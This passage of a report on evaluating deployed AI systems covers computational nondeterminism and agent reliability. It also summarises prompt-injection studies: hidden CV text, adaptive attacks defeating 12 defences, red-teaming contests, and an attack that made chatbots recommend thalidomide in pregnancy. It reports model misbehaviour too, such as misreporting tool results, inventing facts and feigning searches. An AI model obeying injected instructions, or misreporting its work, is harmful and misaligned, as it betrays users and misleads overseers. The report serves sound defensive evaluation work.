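A low flip rate can also mislead. The readmission model ranked patients poorly, yet input changes flipped almost none of its decisions. This is probably because nearly all its scores were far below the 0.50 threshold, so it flagged hardly anyone and few decisions were close enough to flip. Flip rates are easier to judge alongside the number of people flagged. At the benefits agency, which flags 25,000 of 500,000 claims a year, a flip rate of 1% would mean 5,000 changed decisions, equal to a fifth of the number it flags.

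### The same model on different computers

The same model can give different outputs for the same input when it runs on different computers. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once.

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured these effects at Amazon. They trained 180 text classifiers on public collections of film reviews, news and other texts, and kept the 158 that did clearly better than guessing. Repeating a calculation under identical conditions gave identical results, so any difference came from the setting they had changed.

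Servers usually process texts in batches. At full numerical precision, changing the batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. At a lower precision that many services use to save time, changing the batch size shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels for a single text. Another fast method rescales its numbers for each batch, so the other texts in the batch affected the result. Swapping those texts changed up to about 3.7% of labels in the most sensitive type of classifier. An organisation that used such a system to sort applications could give an applicant a different result depending on which other applications were in the batch.

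Padding, the blank filler that brings short texts up to a common length, had the largest effect of any single setting. Changing the padded length altered about 10% of labels overall. All the changes were in classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, where filler on the left shifted the position number of every real word. Numbering only the real words, in both training and use, removed the problem. Padding changed no labels in two newer models that Kasa and colleagues tried, so the 10% figure does not apply to text classifiers in general.

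When organisations move a model to cheaper hardware, they often change several settings at once. Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers from a graphics processor at full precision to an ordinary processor at low precision. The average share of labels that changed ranged from 0.3% for the most stable type of classifier to 5.6% for the least stable, and 39% of one model's labels changed. Average accuracy can hide such changes because new errors may offset corrected ones.

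Rounding can flip a label only when the two leading labels are nearly tied, so a safeguard could save computation by rechecking only the closest cases. In one check, Kasa and colleagues repeated the calculation in the original set-up for the 22% of cases with the narrowest margins, and this caught all 44 flips. Such rechecking would not catch every padding error, because padding changes the input itself and can flip confident predictions.

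Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, report much higher rates for a medical language model, HuatuoGPT2-7B. They put ordinary medical questions to it in a standard set-up and again with the work split between two graphics processors:

| Source of questions | Questions | Different outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical examinations | 14,369 | 3,571 | 24.85% |
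| Chinese medical examinations | 34,253 | 8,838 | 25.80% |
| Medical questions from the web | 16,407 | 7,517 | 45.82% |

Wang and colleagues do not say whether a different output means a different medical answer or only different wording. One changed word early in a reply can alter everything after it, so the share of changed answers may be much lower than the share of changed outputs. They also report no control in which they ran the same set-up twice. In their other experiments, they found disagreements on every question tested for some language models, but they searched for tiny alterations that would make the two set-ups disagree. This is closer to deliberate manipulation than to ordinary use.

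Together, the two studies give a deployer good reason to run its final tests on the computers it will use, and to compare individual decisions as well as averages. They do not provide a typical flip rate for a fraud model that reads forms with fixed fields.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a small difference at one step can change the steps that follow. The same agent can therefore succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even on the same computers. A benchmark's average success rate does not show how often this happens.

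Suppose two agents that issue refunds each succeed on 90% of runs. The first has the same chance of success on every run, and its runs are independent, so its chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The second handles nine tasks in ten correctly every time and fails the tenth every time, so its chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a randomly chosen task is 90%.

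Real agents fall between these extremes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains that repeated runs share hidden conditions, such as the difficulty of the task, and that this makes unbroken success more common than independence would predict. Results from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of financial auditing tasks, show how large the difference can be:

| Model | Success on one run | Eight successes if runs were independent | Eight successes measured |
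|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 5% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 0.1% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | under 0.1% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | under 0.1% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average, but only GLM-5.2 has a set of tasks that it can do dependably.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs. It completed 44 tasks every time, failed 77 every time, and had mixed results on the other 386. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends sorting tasks into these three groups, which gives a deployer more information than the average success rate. The ranking of models can also depend on the measure used. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58%, but second on the estimated chance of 20 successes in a row, at 47%.

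Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran a broader test on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and ran each task five times. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. To measure consistency, they took the share p of successful runs on each task and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs out of five.

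Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Most models performed well even when Rabanser and colleagues made software tools fail at random, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. In customer service, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund.

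These results come from two benchmarks, each with one way of connecting the models to their tools, and another language model judged the breaches. The marking of tests is also a problem. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in the customer service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

An organisation handles a stream of different cases, not the same case eight times, so the average success rate is enough to estimate the expected number of failures in a year, provided the test cases resemble those in use. Repeated runs show whether the failures are predictable. If an agent always fails on refunds in foreign currencies, staff can handle those themselves, but if it fails on one refund in ten of every kind, somebody has to check them all. Repeated runs also matter for fairness, because two people with identical claims should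 get the same decision. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own.

For financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends doing more test runs where mistakes would be costly or results vary, and setting minimum results before testing starts. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a high success rate cannot make up for frequent attempts at prohibited actions.

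### Choosing changes that occur in use

A stress test may expose a weakness that never matters in practice. No hospital moves all its records forward by twelve hours, and D'Amour and colleagues accept that relying on the timing of blood tests may be harmless where that timing is stable. The same objection applies to the input changes in *RISED*, where Bellibatlu and colleagues added random noise and multiplied ages by 1.05 or 1.06 as stand-ins for differences in record-keeping. They describe the noise as a baseline and state that the flip rate depends on the changes chosen, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

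The objection is sound when someone treats a flip rate as a forecast. A forecast also needs the share of cases that the change will affect. Suppose new payroll software alters how 10% of claims record income, and a stress test shows that this flips 4% of those decisions. The agency should expect about 2,000 changed decisions a year. If no such software is coming, the expected number is zero. The objection is much weaker against the experiments on computing set-ups, because organisations routinely change servers and batch sizes.

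An artificial change can still help explain a model. Shifting the clock showed that the kidney models relied partly on hospital routine, which a hospital would want to know before moving its blood tests to the afternoon.

Testers can find realistic changes in several places. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend copying the coding changes that a site will actually go through, such as a new edition of the diagnosis codes or a switch of laboratory units from mg/dL to mmol/L. Data from another clinic, a later year or a different camera also contain real differences. For example, the 2024 telephone survey that Bellibatlu and colleagues used in their tests had dropped the questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, so a heart disease model built on earlier answers would have lost two of its best predictors. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues suggest renaming data fields, reordering responses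 and rewording requests as customers might, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".

D'Amour and colleagues favour tests tailored to each use over a standard set. Writing these tests requires people who know the work. A nurse may know that the night shift records weights differently, and a benefits officer may know that seasonal workers often submit two payslips for one month. Even well-chosen tests will become outdated as databases and tools change, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests after deployment.

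## Tests in which someone tries to manipulate the system

Adversarial tests examine deliberate attempts to make a model fail, rather than accidental failures caused by changes such as new payroll software or a different camera. Their results therefore depend on the attacker as well as on the system.

### Attackers and their routes in

Job applicants can add text to their CVs that software reads but people do not see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found such text in about 1% of them. In more than 90% of cases, the hidden text contained no instructions to the model, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. The share of CVs with hidden text jumped in 2024 and later fell slightly, but the number of these CVs kept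 rising because the total number of applications grew. The true share may be higher, since the detectors could have missed some.

A benefit fraudster controls the answers on a claim form. They could file claims under several false identities, see which ones the benefits agency pays, and adjust their answers on the next claim. This requires no knowledge of machine learning.

If an agent reads emails, documents or web pages, anyone who can write one of these can try to give it instructions, even someone who has no dealings with the organisation. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in outside material, such as a web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards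 and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to the way developers usually combine their own trusted instructions and the material for the task in a single input, with no clear separation between them. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to make the model break its provider's rules, and it can affect an organisation even if all its staff are honest.

### What a test assumes about the attacker

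A tester has to decide what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. Each choice can greatly change the attack success rate.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which most attacks had to make an agent do something harmful without mentioning it in its reply to the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining conditions in about 53% of those, which gives the published attack success rate of 8.5%. An organisation that would lose money whether or not the agent concealed the action should pay more attention to the 16%.

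Contestants also knew more than most real attackers. They saw the whole conversation their text would go into and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. That bound holds only if real attackers are no more inventive than the contestants. In the study of real CVs, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues assume that the typical applicant knows employers use screening software but cannot see the system or experiment with it.

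*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may know the model's complete internal workings, see the scores it gives to possible outputs, or see only the final output. The benefit fraudster has the lowest level, because the only feedback is whether the money arrives. If the agency printed risk scores on its letters, the fraudster could see how far each failed claim was from the threshold.

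The attacker's budget covers attempts, computing time and money. An applicant usually gets one attempt per vacancy, while a fraudster gets one for every false identity. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a great deal of computing power because they want to test whether a defence works, not how much it costs to break. A deployer may reasonably care about the cost too, since few people would spend £10,000 to obtain a £500 payment.

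### Known attacks and new ones

The cheapest method is to replay a fixed set of known attacks. Every version of a system gets the same test, so the results are easy to compare. But providers know these attacks and can train their models to resist them.

CAISI's tests show how misleading the results can be, because the same model looked fairly safe or very unsafe depending on who had written the attacks. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does an ordinary task and encounters a malicious instruction in the data. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to such attacks. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tested them on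 other tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the organisation. The model is long out of date and neither figure applies to current ones, but the effect of who writes the attacks still matters.

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs for the defence under test, or revises after it fails. People can do this by hand, or they can use automated search, in which a program writes many candidate attacks, scores the results and builds on the best. Search can run continuously, but it depends on the scoring. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues found that the program had learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

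In an open contest, an organiser offers prizes to anyone who can break a system. Contests bring in people with many different ideas, but the organiser doesn't control how hard they try or which models they attack.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences for language models. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

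Their automated attacks repeat a loop in which an attacking model proposes some text, the program tries it on the defended system and scores the response, and the best attempts guide the next proposals. In the search version, a language model wrote eight candidates at a time, a second model scored them from 1 to 10, and the search made at most 800 attempts per scenario. In another version, they used reinforcement learning, repeatedly retraining the attacking model to favour whatever had worked.

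Seven of the defences are additions to an existing model. These are the results when the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a known attack | Success of the search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
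| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are filters, which are separate models meant to recognise attacks. PIGuard protected best against attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

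MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task that the attacker is not supposed to know about. If the agent takes the same action again, the outside material probably caused it. With another base model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had the published description. Data Sentinel also relies on a secret, a word that the model must repeat before the system accepts the input. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement learning attack got past it in every case.

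The other four defences did no better. RPO adds protective text to the prompt. Its designers optimised this text against earlier jailbreaks, but the attacks succeeded 98% of the time. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. The attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. AgentDojo's known attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and the search raised it to 96%.

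Without any added defence, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. With the added defences, the search still succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break this model too, but they did not try it.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The entrants beat every challenge. Both the entrants and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

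Success rates per attempt in this contest are a poor measure of the defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of attempts succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place and 9.3% without it, but the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest gave higher scores for shorter attacks, so people who found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, and they may have done this more in some challenges than others.

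The study does not estimate how often anyone would attack these systems in practice, and it gave the automated attacker generous feedback, including the filters' confidence scores. But it is strong evidence against the designers' test method. The designers had used fixed attacks, or general-purpose automated ones with small budgets, and their near-zero attack success rates did not hold when somebody studied the defence before attacking it.

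### The public contests of 2025 and 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run the largest contests. AI companies sponsor many of them, and Gray Swan also tests models for some of the same companies before release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first row below, Dziemian and colleagues the second, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* the third:

| Contest | People | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt | Models |
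|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | about 3.4% | 22 |
| Late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 13 |
| November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% | 26 |

The contests used different tasks and models and defined an attempt differently, so the similar rates do not mean that models stayed equally vulnerable. An attempt was a single message from a contestant in November 2026, but a trial of an attack on an agent in late 2025. For the 2025 contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an overall rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the rate in the table, apparently because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts.

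Comparisons within a contest are more informative. In the spring 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the attacker talks to the agent. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An organisation that tests its agent only by having staff type hostile messages would miss the more dangerous kind of attack.

The attack success rate also differed sharply between models. In late 2025, it ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all of them. Scores on a difficult science test had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with the attack success rate, so more capable models were not reliably safer. In November 2026, the rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5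 Super VL.

Dziemian and colleagues later tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken the contest's Qwen model worked on Opus. An attacker who can break the strongest model therefore has a good chance against an organisation that uses a weaker one, even without knowing which model it uses.

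Counting successful attacks overstates the number of weaknesses. One contestant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but slightly altered copies remained. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection of attacks may consist of the same attack repeated. In the research Zorz describes, training agents on more attacks even left them easier to hijack. Deployers should ask how many distinct failure modes a red team's report contains.

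The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from the company Reflection AI, lists five further rounds of the indirect injection contest between January and August 2026. In October, Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that skilled entrants in 2024 could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. He said that models have since become much harder to break and that attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to try. If he is right, a shortage of skilled attackers could explain part of any fall in attack success rates.

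### Retries and low rates

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
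| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Attempts are seldom independent. CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to practically 100% if every attempt on every task had had an independent 57% chance of success, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could mean that an attack always works on one target in 100 and never on the other 99, so repeating it gains nothing. But if an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and a calculation that assumes independence gives too low a figure.

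The fraud model in the benefits agency's test missed 5 of 20 fraudulent claims, so an ordinary fraudster has about a 25% chance of getting each claim past it. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through would be 94%. The fraudster would have to change the answers each time, because the model would give an identical form the same score. The agency can make this harder by checking identities and investigating clusters of similar claims. Limiting retries may protect the agency more than a slightly better model would.

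The right measure of risk also depends on how much harm one successful attempt does. If 100 applicants each have a 1% chance of cheating their way onto a shortlist, the employer should expect one undeserved interview, which it can tolerate. If a single success lets an attacker empty an account, the organisation needs to know the chance that at least one attempt will succeed.

A low success rate, even with retries included, describes only the attacks that people tried. The rule of three for random test cases cannot put an upper limit on the success rate of future attacks, because it assumes that later cases come from the same mix. Attackers change the mix on purpose by dropping what fails and repeating what works. During the late 2025 contest, successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply around the time that contestants found a template they could reuse. A rate measured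 the day before would have been accurate for the attacks tried so far but of little use for predicting later ones.

A new method of attack can have the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models while training them to resist. OpenAI has compared this kind of reinforcement learning to the way human attackers try strategies and build on what works. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, and human testers in 13%, as SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* report. In one trial, it took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders. Nine months earlier, people had done better than automated search in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. The scenarios and the people were different, so the two results do not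 show a trend, but a company that relied on human testers alone in OpenAI's scenarios would have missed most of the weaknesses GPT-Red found.

### CV screening and medical advice

Most of these tests involve general office tasks. Two experiments looked at decisions that directly affect people.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, took real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements and selected 150 pairs of a job and a candidate. A language model rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers then added one of four kinds of manipulation at one of four places in the profile, and counted an attack as successful if the rating went up. These are some of the results, averaged over the four places:

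| Model | Instruction to the model | Invented experience | Hidden keywords | False changes to the job's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 8% | 51% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 13% | 40% | 7% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 21% | 17% | 9% | 38% |

GPT-5 Mini was several times easier to manipulate when it did little reasoning before answering. An employer that tested the slower setting and then switched to the faster one to save money would in effect be using a system it had not tested. The models ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness, so a few ratings may have risen by chance.

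Hidden keywords were the most common trick in the real CVs, but they were the least effective in most of the set-ups that Mu and colleagues tested. In ten of the twelve set-ups, they raised the rating in 7% to 23% of the cases where they were used. The highest figures may therefore overstate the damage to hiring so far, but applicants could easily switch to a more effective trick.

Mu and colleagues also added a one-sentence rule telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. For GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, the rule cut the attack success rate from about 95% to about 32%. Their summary figures for this defence are much less encouraging, with a 10.1% reduction in successful attacks and a 12.5% increase in false rejections. Those rejections would harm honest applicants, and a test that measured only attacks would not detect them.

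*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot. It used 12 scenarios, from high blood pressure to nausea in pregnancy, and ran each three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without an attack, giving 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The attack altered the patient's third message so that the model would recommend an unsuitable or dangerous treatment, in some cases by supplying fabricated research.

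The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in four of the controls (3.7%). Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant and refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it every time.

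Lee and colleagues then tried a refined attack with the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. It succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, which would still be alarming for this drug.

The assumptions about the attacker matter more here than the sample size. The attacker has to change the patient's words before they reach the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension. Anyone with such control over the browser might also be able to alter the chatbot's reply directly, and no improvement to the model would prevent that. The result is more relevant to a hospital whose chatbot reads documents or web pages that outsiders can edit, although Lee and colleagues did not test that route. No clinician reviewed the chatbot's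 advice in the experiment, though one might in a hospital.

### What defenders can do with the results

People who build and defend these systems can accept that no attack test proves a system secure and still find the tests worth running, partly because the results help buyers choose. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that contestants broke every model but that the models differed sharply, and argues that such comparisons can inform users about the risks of each. The late 2025 ranking has some support beyond the raw counts. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, who did not know which model they were attacking, and the order changed little during the contest.

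The top of the ranking is more reliable than the bottom. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the collected attacks on every model, Opus was still the hardest to break, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the contest, failed against 45% of them, but two other models did worse. Rankings can also depend on the kind of work. Opus was more vulnerable when it operated a computer through the screen than when it called software tools, whereas most models showed the reverse, so a buyer should look for results on tasks like its own.

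Attack tests also find faults that providers can repair. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed against direct prompt injections one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. That is a large improvement against the kind of attack GPT-Red produces. However, training MetaSecAlign on known attacks did not stop new ones, which is a reason to have someone else attack a repaired model before relying on it.

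A defence that experts can beat may still stop most of the people who try to manipulate a system in practice. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters block some unsophisticated attacks and recommend them as part of a wider defence. To find hidden text in CVs, Zhang and colleagues compare what a person would see on the page with what the software extracts. This check works on hidden keywords as well as hidden instructions, and hireEZ now uses their detectors.

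The most durable protection is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict an agent's powers and keep outside material from controlling its actions. In one such design, the agent plans all its steps before reading any outside material, so a hostile document cannot add a new step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their study because the attack would certainly fail in most of their scenarios. They add that the designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. For example, an agent whose job is to read a letter and do what it requires cannot plan every step in advance.

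Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, tested a related idea for hiring, keeping the text of a CV separate from the instructions to the model. On artificial CVs with nine ways of hiding text, separation alone stopped every attack, while a full set of filters without it let 16.7% through. Barach built both the defence and the test, so this result needs the same caution as the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned. Separation is also aimed at instructions, so a model that ignores hidden instructions may still count false qualifications hidden in a CV.

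The benefits agency could let an agent that reads claimants' letters draft a change of bank details but not make it. An officer would then call the claimant on a number already on file to confirm the change. A hostile letter might still fool the agent, but the attacker would also have to fool the officer and the claimant before any money moved.

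## Studies that compare test forecasts with later behaviour

Anyone who relies on a test is making a forecast. If the benefits agency finds no severe errors in 1,000 past claims, it expects few in the coming year. Predictive validity is how well such forecasts match behaviour in real use. Measuring it means recording a forecast, putting the system into use and then counting failures the same way as in the test. OpenAI published such a comparison for ChatGPT in June 2026.

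### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
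4. Have another language model mark each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies marked is the forecast.
5. After release, mark the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven concern content the model should not produce, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others involve misleading the user, for example by inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

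The study compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's existing test on difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. The other was that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

Among the kinds of content that the difficult prompts cover, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the extremist-content prompts, so the test could not detect a change. In real use, the rate for this content rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

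Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcome for only four of the 13 changes, all of which concerned GPT-5.4. The forecasts from the simulation were right for all four, and those from the difficult prompts were right for two. For the other nine changes, the researchers ran the simulation on models that OpenAI had already released.

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

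These are some of the individual results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
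| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was a good predictor of the roughly threefold increase in how often GPT-5.4 misreported tool results, but the old rates were better predictors of harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking.

Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate for 11 of them, but its average score on the measure chosen in advance was slightly worse. It had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but for only 3 of the 9 steadier ones, and nobody knows before release which rates will change.

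### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts and describes the worst errors as roughly ten times larger.

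A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live service or because users start asking for different things. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after its release. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any systematic difference from the real rates had to come from the replay set-up. They then isolated the effect of what users asked by comparing replays based on GPT-5.2's conversations with replays based on GPT-5.4's.

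The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was running their replays through different software from the live service. They have since fixed this but have not published a check of the corrected version against a later release.

The timing of the forecasts also matters. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts were more accurate than those from the difficult prompts for eight of nine kinds of content, but the number fell to six after the researchers found and corrected a mistake in calculating the forecasts from the difficult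 prompts. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, were more accurate for seven of the nine, but by a margin that chance could explain (p = 0.13).

The forecast and the outcome can agree and still both be wrong, because the same language model graded both. If the model missed half of all invented facts before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while both were half the true rate.

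Even less evidence supports the search for unlisted misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that such a search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which this behaviour first appeared, but this is only one success, and the failure was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect simulations of this size to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Extrapolating from near misses might help estimate the rates of rarer failures, but with the large errors that Jones and colleagues found.

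### What the study leaves out for organisations

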